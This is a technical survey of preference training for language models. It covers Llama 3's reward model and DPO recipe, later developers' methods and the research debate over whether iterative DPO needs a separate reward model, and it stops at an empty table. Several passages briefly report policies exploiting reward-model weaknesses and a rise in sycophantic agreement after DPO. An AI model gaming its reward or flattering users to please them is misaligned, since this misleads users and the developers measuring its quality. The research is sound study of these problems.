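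The reward model was used mainly for rejection sampling. If the scores of a policy's answers to a prompt are normally distributed, the best of 10 answers scores on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 scores 2.0 above. Fine-tuning on the best answers makes the model's typical answer more like them, although the score never enters the loss. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, note that the reward model in Llama 3 "only filters". This describes the mechanism correctly, but the filtering mattered a great deal because models had written most of the training data. Fine-tuning the largest models took 8,500 to 9,000 steps, more than DPO did.

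Meta also used the reward model to rate the quality of its fine-tuning data. It accepted an example if the reward score was in the top quarter, or if Llama 3, prompted as a judge, gave it the highest rating. The two methods often disagreed, and combining them this way found the largest share of the good examples in Meta's internal test. The prompted model was therefore useful alongside the reward model, but not a simple substitute for it. For mathematics, Meta trained additional reward models on final results and on individual reasoning steps. It used them to remove faulty solutions and, on harder problems, to guide a search for correct ones.

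Tool use, such as calling a search engine or running code, was the one exception. Rejection sampling brought no gain there on Meta's benchmarks, so the team left it out. For each message, annotators compared two candidates and edited one if both had major problems. This is the closest *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* comes to testing whether the reward model can be dropped, but it concerns only the reward model's role in rejection sampling for tool use.

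A result from programming suggests the opposite. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own synthetic code did not help, and could even make it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs through a parser, a linter (a program that looks for likely errors) and unit tests, had the model revise any that failed, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check. The model could learn from its own output only with this feedback, though for code a program could provide it.

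### The DPO settings

Meta set β to 0.1 and the learning rate to 10⁻⁵, but gives no particular reason for either. The original DPO paper also used β = 0.1 by default, but with a learning rate ten times lower. Meta made its other choices to address known problems with DPO.

Llama 3's chat format surrounds each message with special tokens that mark who is speaking and where the message ends. The same tokens appear in the chosen and rejected answers, so the DPO loss raises their probability in one and lowers it in the other. These effects do not simply cancel, because the text before the tokens differs. Meta saw models repeat the end of an answer over and over or stop abruptly, and suspected that this conflict was the cause. It therefore masked the formatting tokens in both answers, excluding them from the loss.

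The second change was an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(y_w).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(y_w)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen answer, the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning. It addresses the weakness in the earlier worked example, where a policy with log-probabilities of −40 and −41 had the same DPO loss as one with −44 and −45. Summed over the whole answer, the term adds 8.0 to the first policy's loss and 8.8 to the second's, so training favours the policy that makes the chosen answer more likely. Averaging over tokens would shrink this difference but not reverse it. Meta found that the term also helped preserve the desired format.

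Finally, at each of the reward modeling, fine-tuning and DPO stages, Meta averaged the weights of models from several runs with different data or hyperparameters. Developers usually average weights so that the result depends less on any single run.

DPO was a fairly light adjustment in this recipe. Meta trained it only on short conversations, which did not worsen the model's performance on long documents. Meta attributed this to the small number of DPO steps.

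### Why the reward model got more data than DPO

In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, except near-ties, but ran DPO on only the latest batches for each skill. It wanted DPO to train on answers resembling those of the current policy, and the best models from previous rounds had generated the newest pairs. For the reward model, Meta followed its practice from Llama 2, but there are also good reasons for the difference, based on what each model learns.

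Because a reward model learns to judge text, an answer that annotators found evasive in the first round is still a useful example in the sixth, even if the current policy would never write it. Old comparisons also widen the range of text the model can judge, which matters because it has to score varied material, including answers from specialised models and synthetic data. New comparisons guard against the loss of accuracy that Nie and colleagues measured on later data.

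Old pairs are less useful for DPO because they go stale as the policy changes. They could even do harm in Meta's version, which adds a log-likelihood term on the chosen answer. If that answer is worse than what the policy now writes, the term would train the policy to imitate it.

Even the newest pairs were not strictly on-policy, because two models from earlier rounds had written the answers, while DPO was training a newly fine-tuned model.

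This division of the data meant that the reward model also preserved earlier judgements. Each round restarted from the pretrained weights, and DPO training mostly excluded the older pairs. By the sixth round, first-round judgements could influence the policy mainly through the reward model and the answers it selected. A developer who copied the recipe without a reward model would need to put the old pairs back into DPO, with the drawbacks just described, or lose much of the information in the early annotations.

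### What DPO replaced

Llama 3 took most of its procedure from *Llama 2*. Until the fourth version of the Llama 2 chat model, Meta used the reward scores only for rejection sampling. After that, it applied PPO to the rejection-sampled model before sampling again. Llama 3 replaced PPO with DPO, which removed the need for a reward model in that step, but Meta still used one in other parts of the procedure.

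Meta explains the change in one sentence. It had tried PPO and similar algorithms, and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval, which uses instructions a program can check, such as a required word count. Meta gives no scores, and does not describe how it set up PPO or how long it spent tuning it. A team member quoted by Lambert on Interconnects said that the simple loop of rejection sampling, fine-tuning and DPO performed best and was easy to reproduce. People working on code, mathematics and other skills could prepare their data independently and feed it into the same loop. Lambert thought that DPO was easier to scale, but that online reinforcement learning could eventually reach higher performance.

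The comparison is also hard to interpret because PPO learns from a reward model's scores, whereas DPO in Llama 3 learned directly from human labels. Replacing one with the other therefore changes the labeller as well as the algorithm. Part of DPO's advantage may have come from avoiding the reward model's errors, particularly on precise instructions, where a learned score can easily fail to reflect that an answer is ten words too long. If so, the comparison supports training the policy directly on human labels. It does not show that the policy would have done as well if the reward model had not selected fine-tuning data.

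Llama 3 is good evidence that a large model can be aligned without PPO. It doesn't show whether refreshed preferences make a reward model unnecessary, because the procedure used both throughout. To test that, Meta would have needed a second series of rounds with the same prompts, human comparisons and amount of fine-tuning, but with answers picked at random or by a judge other than the reward model. It published no such experiment.

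### What later developers kept

Other developers have since changed the recipe in different ways. The table compares Llama 3 with six later models, drawing on Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025), Mistral AI's *Ministral 3* (2026), and Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Most of these are open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their preference training.

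| Model | Date | Training on fresh answers | DPO | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds with human labels | At the end of each round | Selects fine-tuning data |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Online reinforcement learning | Light final stage | Not mentioned |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | Reinforcement learning | None | Scores open-ended answers |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Reinforcement learning, after DPO on fixed pairs | Before reinforcement learning | Not the source of the main DPO labels |
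| Ministral 3 | January 2026 | Online DPO | Main stage after fine-tuning | Ranks each pair |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Several iterations of RLHF for chat | None | Scores chat answers, selects fine-tuning data |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | RLHF for chat | None | Scores chat answers |

DPO was central to Llama 3, but for Llama 4 Meta moved it to the end, after a short stage of supervised fine-tuning and a long stage of online reinforcement learning. Meta had found that fine-tuning and DPO can constrain a model too tightly, so that it explores less during reinforcement learning and becomes less accurate in reasoning, coding and mathematics. In Llama 4, DPO was used to correct remaining problems with answer quality. Meta does not specify where the rewards for reinforcement learning came from. It kept a kind of refresh for prompts, alternating between training the model and using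 it to discard prompts that had become too easy.

Alibaba kept the reward model for Qwen3 and used no DPO. The last training stage for the largest Qwen3 models was reinforcement learning on more than twenty kinds of task, with three sources of reward. Fixed rules scored answers that could be checked precisely. When a task had a reference answer, an older Qwen model scored the new answer against it. For everything else, Alibaba trained a reward model on human preferences, because it can score answers to a much broader range of questions.

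The Allen Institute did almost the reverse with Olmo 3, moving from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses programs or similar checks to determine whether an answer is right. The institute found that reinforcement learning brought larger improvements after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of side effects of preference training, 125,000 of the preference pairs set an answer by Qwen3-32B against one by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model's answer was always marked as chosen, so nobody had to read either answer to label the pair. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations.

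Olmo 3 shows that DPO can be useful in a competitive open model without a trained reward model to label its data. It does not show that refreshing makes this possible, because the pairs were fixed and other models had written the answers in the first group. The same study also found that the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The rate was lower after DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone than after DPO on the pairs labelled by model size, so the choice of labeller mattered here too.

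Mistral's procedure for Ministral 3 is the closest to iterative DPO, taken to its limit. For each training example, the current policy generates two answers at a temperature of 0.7, and a pairwise reward model picks the better one. Mistral found that this matched human preferences significantly better than either supervised fine-tuning or offline DPO. It also helped reduce answers that never end, which a fixed dataset is unlikely to contain. Refreshing the answers clearly helped here, with a reward model labelling them.

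Nvidia's models are the clearest example of how reward models have changed. Nvidia trained Nemotron 340B with a variant of DPO that uses reward scores, but it uses reinforcement learning for the newer Nemotron 3 series. The reward model for this series is generative, meaning it is a language model that reasons about the answers in writing before scoring them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an early version, trained on two collections of human preferences and some synthetic safety data. Nvidia chose a generative reward model because several studies had found that this type generalises better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and is harder for a policy to exploit.

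The problem returned in Nvidia's work on Nemotron 3 Ultra, where Nvidia observed that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited the reward model's weaknesses, especially when the reward model was smaller than the policy. In response, Nvidia built a new reward model from Ultra itself and trained it on more data. The team then ran several iterations of chat training, looking for weaknesses after each one and collecting data to address them. Because the reward model can follow written principles, the team could change what it rewarded without retraining it. Nvidia also used a reward model to choose the best of several answers for its chat fine-tuning data. Llama 3 used the same filter, but Nvidia's answers came from GLM-5, another company's model.

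For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia trained another version of the reward model, with a penalty for long reasoning to reduce the compute needed to run it, and added newly collected preference data to the RLHF training. The reward model now compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4. Previously, it compared the policy's answers with one another. More than two years after Llama 3, Nvidia was still collecting preferences and retraining a reward model, but had no DPO stage.

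The reward model's influence on the finished model has become less direct, however. Lambert and Timbers describe a method that spread in 2026, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which developers train a separate teacher for each area and then combine them in one student. The student writes an answer, and for each token $y_t$ the relevant teacher $\pi_T$ gives the training signal

$$\log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

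where $\pi_S$ is the student and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Not every developer does this. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, for example, went from fine-tuning to joint reinforcement learning on text and images. In Nemotron 3.5 Super, the teacher trained with the reward model received 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second.

This signal is closely related to DPO's implicit reward. The student and the teachers of Nemotron 3.5 Super branch off from the same checkpoint, so at the start of distillation the student is identical to the model from which each teacher's training began. With that model as the reference, the signals over an answer's tokens sum to $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is the teacher's implicit reward divided by β. The student thus learns the reward model's preferences from a policy already trained on them.

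## Three answers to whether the reward model can go

In late 2023, just after the first large open models trained with DPO appeared, Lambert listed open questions about the method in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*. He asked whether stable, large-scale training requires a reward model separate from the policy, which the leading laboratories used. He also asked whether DPO's implicit reward behaves like an ordinary reward model's score, and how DPO can make up for getting no feedback on new samples. Refresh rounds supply that feedback, but researchers still disagree about whether they also make the reward model unnecessary.

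### Yes: fresh answers with direct labels are enough

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, attribute the weakness of offline DPO to its stale data. Fine-tuning the policy on the dataset before DPO reduces the initial mismatch between the pairs and the policy's own answers, but does not stop it from growing during training. A reward model could label fresh answers, but Guo and colleagues argue that it would have a similar mismatch, because it was trained on the same old answers and would have to score new ones.

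One solution is to use a large language model as the judge instead of a reward model. At every training step, the policy generates two answers to a prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on the pair with the DPO loss. The judge compares each pair in both orders, which cancels any bias toward the answer shown first. A developer who wants shorter answers can change the judge's instructions without retraining a reward model. The judge can also be much more capable than the policy, so that its labels add knowledge the old preference pairs lacked.

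Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, object mainly to freezing the reward model. Human judgement limits what such a model can learn, and once frozen it cannot improve along with the policy. They therefore have the policy grade its own answers from 0 to 5. Because grading is itself an instruction-following task, they hope that training the policy to follow instructions will also make it better at grading. Some human judgement still goes in at the start, through 1,630 worked grading examples that agree with human rankings. They describe the result as a reward model that keeps learning inside the policy, so they remove the separate network but keep a reward model. They expect the improvement to level off eventually.

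The proposal that takes the fewest resources is to label new pairs with the implicit reward. A DPO-trained policy already defines a reward function, so a second network trained on the same pairs looks redundant. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sample sixteen answers to each prompt, score each by its implicit reward minus a length penalty, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They also mix in human-preference data from the original DPO training, because they consider the implicit reward an imperfect guide to what people want.

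A separate reward model also takes time to train and memory to run, and it makes errors that the policy can learn to exploit, as version 12 of Meta's chat characters did. These are good arguments against a frozen reward model, but they are weaker against one that developers keep retraining on new human comparisons, as Meta did for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Guo and colleagues, however, want to avoid the expense of those comparisons. A policy can exploit a prompted judge too, which is partly why Guo and colleagues used a different language model for their automatic evaluation.

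### No: a separate model learns more from the same preferences

The case for a separate reward model starts from a finding by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Given a fixed set of human comparisons, training a reward model on them and using it to label fresh answers usually works better than training the policy on them directly. This is puzzling because the reward model's labels contain no new information about what people prefer, however many answers it labels. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. Direct training should therefore work at least as well.

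They attribute this to a gap between generation and verification. For many tasks, recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one. In their maze example, learning a reward function requires only some examples in which a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is preferred to another path, while learning a policy requires enough comparisons to establish the best direction in every cell.

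A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy has to choose each token in view of everything that could follow it. DPO's implicit reward consists of the policy's token probabilities, so fitting it means learning the harder task. The DPO derivation showed that rewards and policies correspond, but getting a reward from a policy takes only a logarithm, while getting a policy from a reward takes reinforcement learning or something like it. On this account, a separate reward model helps because training tends to find a fairly simple one, so the developer needs to search only among policies that are optimal for simple reward functions.

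Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, point to a concrete difference between the two kinds of model, even when they share an architecture. Let $h(x,y)$ be the network's internal representation of a prompt and answer, a list of $d$ numbers. The explicit reward model multiplies it by $d$ weights to get a score, while the implicit reward adds up a term for each token:

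$$r_\phi(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Each token probability depends on a final layer with $d$ weights for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-3-8B, this layer has about 525 million weights, while the reward model's last layer has 4,096. A more flexible model can fit more patterns, including accidental ones, so it may need more data to find the right one. The difference in counts is weak evidence at best, since both models also train billions of weights in the layers below.

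The difference between implicit and explicit reward models may matter more when preferences are refreshed. Each round brings answers from a changed policy, often to new prompts, so the labeller must judge material unlike its training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two are about equally accurate on familiar data, but that the implicit reward model loses more accuracy on unfamiliar data. The paper concludes that iterative DPO should include an explicit reward model.

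Zhang, Zhou and Cai conclude, more surprisingly, that if the separate reward model accounts for much of the gain, a developer could keep it and skip the refreshing. They train a reward model on the fixed pairs and use its estimated probabilities to soften the original labels, so that the policy learns to prefer one answer with, say, 80% probability rather than with certainty. This is nearly the reverse of what Guo and colleagues recommend, although Zhang, Zhou and Cai accept that fresh answers probably also contribute.

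Swamy and colleagues expect a separate reward model to lose its advantage if preference data are unlimited, or if judging an answer is as complicated as writing it.

### Reinforcement learning can go, but the scorer stays

Many developers have compromised, more through practice than argument, by dropping PPO but keeping a reward model. They use it to label new answers, as Xu and colleagues and *RLHF Workflow* did, or to filter them, as Meta did for Llama 3.

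The main reason to keep a separate scorer is that the best available judge is often too slow or expensive to consult about every answer. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to plan alignment research and the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 serves as the expert, reasoning for up to 32,000 tokens before it scores a plan. Training directly on the expert's scores sets the upper limit for performance but is impractical, so a second copy of Haiku, guided by the expert's written comments, does most of the scoring. Because Haiku is trained with reinforcement learning, the example supports keeping a scorer but doesn't show that reinforcement learning can be dropped.

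A separate reward model also adapts more easily to new kinds of training data. Lambert noted in the Interconnects post that if developers collect preferences in another form, such as rankings of several answers, DPO has to be derived again for that form, which may not be possible. Developers can instead train a reward model on the new data and use it to produce ordinary preference pairs. They can also test the reward model before using it, and reuse it on the next policy.

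Scores also contain more information than pairs. Two answers that score 9 and 8 form the same preference pair as two that score 9 and 2. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) criticize Guo and colleagues' method on these grounds in *Direct Advantage Regression*. They have an AI judge score answers and use the scores to weight examples in supervised fine-tuning. Their method needs no reinforcement learning, but it doesn't use DPO either.

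The popularity of the compromise is weak evidence that the reward model is necessary, because developers rarely publish a comparison with a model trained without one. The compromise also drops reinforcement learning, but not every developer has done so, since Qwen3 and Nvidia's recent models use it.

### What "iterative DPO" refers to

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers use the term "iterative DPO". They agree that it means training in rounds on newly generated answers, but not on whether it includes a trained reward model.

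| Work | Labeller in "iterative DPO" | Separate trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A fixed reward model | Required |
| Guo and colleagues | A reward model; they call their own method online AI feedback | Required |
| Yuan and colleagues | The policy, prompted to grade its own answers | Not used |
| Chen and colleagues | Any source of preferences | Optional |
| Lin and colleagues | An explicit reward model or the implicit reward | Optional |
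| Zhang, Zhou and Cai | A preference model trained on the original pairs | Required |

The claim that iterative DPO needs no reward model is therefore true of the loop that Yuan and colleagues run, but false by definition in the paper by Zhang, Zhou and Cai. The common finding that iterative DPO beats offline DPO is just as ambiguous. In the loop that Xu and colleagues introduced, the policy starts training on its own answers at the same time as a reward model enters the procedure. Readers can therefore take the result as a reason to drop the reward model or to keep it, depending on whether they credit the fresh answers or the reward model for the improvement.

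The researchers also start from different assumptions. Guo and colleagues assume that a capable judge is available throughout training, and ask whether training a reward model is still necessary. Swamy and colleagues assume a fixed set of comparisons, and ask whether fitting a reward model to them first produces a better policy. The answer could be no to the first question and yes to the second. Llama 3 doesn't settle either question, because Meta had both a reward model and new human labels in every round.

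The term "reward model" is also ambiguous. Guo and colleagues say their method has no reward model because they don't train a scorer, although a large language model judges answers instead. Yuan and colleagues use the term for the policy itself when it grades answers.

### Where they disagree

With the terms sorted out, four points remain on which the evidence could favour one side or another.

1. Why do fresh samples help? Guo and colleagues think that a policy improves when it gets feedback on its own answers. That is easy to accept when a person or a stronger model supplies the feedback. It is harder to explain when the labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, and here Swamy and colleagues credit the reward model's easier learning task.

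2. Can the implicit reward label new answers? If it does so as well as a separate model trained on the same pairs, that model is redundant as a labeller. Chen and colleagues think the implicit reward is good enough for answers from the policy that defines it. Lin and colleagues doubt that it remains reliable as prompts and answers change.

3. Can new labels go straight to the policy? Even with a good outside judge, a developer must choose between training the policy on the judge's labels and first using them to train a reward model. Direct training avoids the reward model's errors. A reward model can spread a few expensive labels over many answers, and if Swamy and colleagues are right, it also learns more from each label.

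4. Does the DPO update itself cost anything? Suppose that DPO and a reinforcement-learning algorithm both train on fresh answers scored by the same reward model. DPO reduces the scores to pairs and usually discards most of the answers, while reinforcement learning can use every score. Meta nevertheless preferred DPO for Llama 3, whereas Lambert expected more from online reinforcement learning in the long run. The experiments by Swamy and colleagues cannot decide between them: despite the subtitle *The Value of Reinforcement Learning in Fine-Tuning*, they used the DPO loss for both the offline and the online policies.

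## Why fresh samples help when no new human labels are added

The puzzle left over from the previous section is why DPO on fresh answers labelled by a reward model usually beats offline DPO, when both start from the same human comparisons. The comparisons $D$ determine the reward model $\hat r$, and the reward model determines the new labels $L$. If $P$ stands for what people really prefer, the data-processing inequality gives

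$$I(P; L) \le I(P; \hat r) \le I(P; D),$$

where the mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. A million fresh labels would not change this.

The inequality limits what an ideal learner could extract from the data. A neural network that makes one pass over its training set is far from ideal, so fresh samples must help because of how policies and reward models learn.

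### When the reward model makes no difference

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the detour through a reward model changes nothing at all. Any policy can serve as a scorer if we take the log-probability of an answer, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, as its score. Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the scoring functions that policies can represent in this way. Leave out the reference model for the moment, and replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. Let $\hat r$ be the reward function that makes the recorded comparisons most probable under the Bradley–Terry model, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that does so when its log-probabilities are the scores. Then

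$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + \mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

Reinforcement learning on the reward model therefore returns the policy that direct training finds.

Both fits maximize the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so if there is only one maximizer, $\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$. The best policy for a reward $\hat r$ is proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, by the argument used to derive DPO but with a uniform reference model. Since $e^{\hat r} = \hat\pi$, whose probabilities already add up to one, $\hat\pi$ is already the best policy and reinforcement learning would not change it.

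A second theorem extends the same conclusion to DPO with the reference model included. It also assumes that the network can represent the best possible policy, both for the DPO loss and for the same loss without a reference model. Both theorems assume perfect optimization, but they hold regardless of how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible answers. A shortage of data is therefore not enough to explain the gap.

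The assumption of a single maximizer is questionable. A finite set of comparisons provides little information about most of the answers a model could write, so many scoring functions fit the comparisons equally well. Swamy and colleagues point out that the argument then applies to the whole set of solutions. But two training procedures with the same set of solutions may still pick different ones.

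Another of their theorems concerns fresh samples that nobody judges. SPIN, a method for imitating example answers, trains on pairs in which the example always beats the policy's own sample. With a linear loss in place of DPO's logistic one, the expected update is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

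Lowering the probability of all one's own samples indiscriminately has no effect on average.

### The gap remains in a controlled test

Swamy and colleagues then looked for the gap in an experiment designed to approximate the theorems' conditions. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. The models came from Pythia, a family of open research models, and ranged from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons. The reward model added only a linear layer that outputs the score.

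For the refreshed policy, Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and paired the top one with the bottom one. They trained on these pairs with DPO, using the same hyperparameters as for the offline policy. They call this online DPO, but they drew all the samples in one batch before training, so it is a single refresh round.

With GPT-4o as judge, the refreshed policy beat human-written summaries more often than the other policy did, even though both started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps. The gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller and smaller fractions of the human data.

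A refresh round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the original pairs did. This comparison is less clean because the refresh round used the DPO-trained policy as its new reference model, while offline DPO kept the old one. The new reference leaves more room to move away from the starting point. However, the policy also did better on the training objective itself, so the improvement was not limited to GPT-4o's judgments.

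### Five explanations that fall short

A policy may learn more from answers it would actually give. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) came to this view in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* after testing several alternatives. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on those answers come from a model trained on the old pairs, and that anyone who has this reward model could in principle compute the best policy without sampling. Both points are correct, but the second assumes unlimited computing power, so fresh samples may still help in practice even though they are unnecessary in theory.

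Another possible explanation for the gap is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap, because adding an explicit KL penalty to offline DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and some methods do well with no reference model. They also note that their offline and refreshed policies had the same regularizer. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the DPO loss restrains a policy only on the answers in its pairs. For the refreshed policy, those were its own answers, where restraint matters most.

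Fresh samples might also make the optimization easier, even if they are redundant. Swamy and colleagues compare this to filling in extra squares of a Sudoku that already has only one solution. To test the idea, they nearly tripled the number of fresh pairs by adding prompts from the fine-tuning data, but the win rate hardly changed. This counts against the idea, although the first batch may have supplied most of the benefit.

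The fourth explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human comparisons included summaries from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset using only samples from the fine-tuned starting model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. A refresh round still improved the policy trained with offline DPO, so the improvement cannot require varied data.

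Finally, reward models might generalize better to unfamiliar answers. This would matter when the best answers are ones the starting model rarely gives, as in cases that Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Swamy and colleagues confirmed that explicit reward models chose better summaries from a batch than implicit rewards did. But the explicit models were already more accurate on held-out comparisons of familiar answers. Their better generalization may follow from that higher accuracy, which would itself need explaining.

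### Scoring as the easier task

That leaves the explanation that Swamy and colleagues favour, that scoring is easier to learn than writing. In mathematical terms, a policy must learn to rate each possible next token $a$ after a partial answer $s$, and the ideal rating is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ continuing } (s,a)} e^{r(x,y)},$$

a sum over every way in which the answer could continue. (The weight β is 1 here, and the reference model is again left out.) The reward $r$ may be a simple function even when this sum is complicated. Offline DPO has to learn the ratings $Q$ directly from the comparisons. With a reward model, the comparisons need only determine $r$, and further training works out $Q$ from it at the cost of computation.

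The theorem that the two routes agree assumes that the reward model and policy can represent the same functions. Swamy and colleagues argue that the routes can still differ because training tends to find a simple reward function even when the network could represent complicated ones. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the reward-model route yields, from the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, the one that best fits the comparisons. Offline DPO searches among all policies, and there is no known convenient way to impose the same restriction on it directly.

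In experiments on picking the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. These results fit the view that judging summaries is fairly easy.

Swamy and colleagues also tested two tasks on which the advantage should disappear. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which took hardly any planning. A refresh round raised the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A perfect scorer for this task needs the human summary, and copying that summary would earn the top score. The refresh round brought no gain here, though a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so the policy could still improve.

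These tests are clever, but each changes more than the difficulty of scoring. A policy that writes two words has little room to drift from the answers in the old pairs, so refreshing should matter less under almost any theory. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that has not memorized the human summaries probably labels poorly, and poor labels would cancel the benefit of refreshing, whatever causes it.

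The experiment with the narrow dataset also fits the account less well than Swamy and colleagues suggest. The original pairs in that experiment already came from the starting model. Sampling from that model again and labelling the new samples with the reward model did only about as well as offline DPO. If the ease of learning a scorer were the whole explanation, the reward model's labels should have helped there too. Results improved only with samples from the newly trained policy, as one would expect if fresh answers matter in themselves.

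Swamy and colleagues also expect the gap to disappear with unlimited human comparisons. It has stayed constant so far in the summarization data, but 93,000 comparisons may be far too few. Researchers also dispute whether ease of scoring explains the weakness of DPO's implicit reward, a question the next section discusses.

### An explicit model without the refreshing

Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested whether a developer can keep the reward model and skip the refreshing. DP3O, their method of softening the original labels, uses the explicit model's estimate $\hat p$ of the probability that the recorded winner really is better. It trains the policy toward the target

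$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where α sets the weight of the original label. If α is 0 and $\hat p$ is 0.7, the policy stops widening the gap between the two answers when its implicit rewards differ by 0.85, since σ(0.85) is 0.7. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing.

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 4,700 training prompts from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human judge, relabelling the training pairs and later scoring the finished policies, so the researchers knew the "true" preferences exactly. The refreshed policies went through three rounds, each with a third of the prompts and eight answers per prompt. Each win rate below is the average of a policy's win rates against the starting model's answers and against the chosen answers in the dataset.

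| Answers in the pairs | Source of the labels | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Simulated judge | 63.3 |
| Original | Judge, softened by explicit model (DP3O) | 68.0 |
| Three refresh rounds | Policy's implicit reward | 66.8 |
| Three refresh rounds | Explicit model | 72.7 |
| Three refresh rounds | Explicit model, as probabilities | 74.3 |

DP3O closes half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, scoring 4.7 points above offline DPO and 4.7 below iterative DPO (72.7, in the fourth row), so Zhang, Zhou and Cai are generous in calling it comparable to iterative DPO. Measured against the chosen answers alone, DP3O wins 53.2% of the time and iterative DPO 61.1%. The test set had 2,500 prompts, so the sampling error of a win rate is about one point. DP3O does save time, taking 1.55 hours to train against 2.67.

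In the table, refreshing without an explicit reward model adds 3.5 points to offline DPO, and using an explicit reward model without refreshing adds 4.7. Doing both, with soft labels, adds 11.0, more than the sum of the separate gains. So each helps, and each seems to make the other more useful. The comparison isn't perfectly balanced, because the refreshed pairs contain the best and worst of eight answers, while the original pairs came from only two. Still, the figures don't support crediting the whole gain to either the reward model or the fresh answers alone.

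Softening the labels does not by itself improve results. Two older variants of DPO, which soften every label by the same amount, scored 54.7 and 58.3, both below ordinary DPO. Softening the labels with the implicit reward instead of the explicit reward model also gave worse results.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai repeated part of the experiment with a prompted language model as the judge, to test whether the explicit model had done well because it had the same Bradley–Terry form as the simulated judge. The explicit model still predicted 82.4% of the new judge's preferences, and DP3O still worked best with the explicit model's probabilities.

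They also trained two versions of Pythia-1.4B, one with a score output and one with the DPO loss, on pairs whose winners they had assigned at random. The DPO-trained model learned the random labels almost perfectly, while the explicit reward model did no better than guessing. The central assumption of the equivalence theorems is that both models have access to the same functions, but ordinary training evidently does not give them that access, even though the networks differ only in their last layer. The result also plausibly explains why the explicit model's labels were better, since a model that memorizes less has to rely more on patterns that recur.

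### When the original labels are bad

An explicit reward model passes on the errors in its training data, and refreshing the preference data can multiply them. Zhang, Zhou and Cai reversed a random share of the training labels and ran the same methods again.

| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
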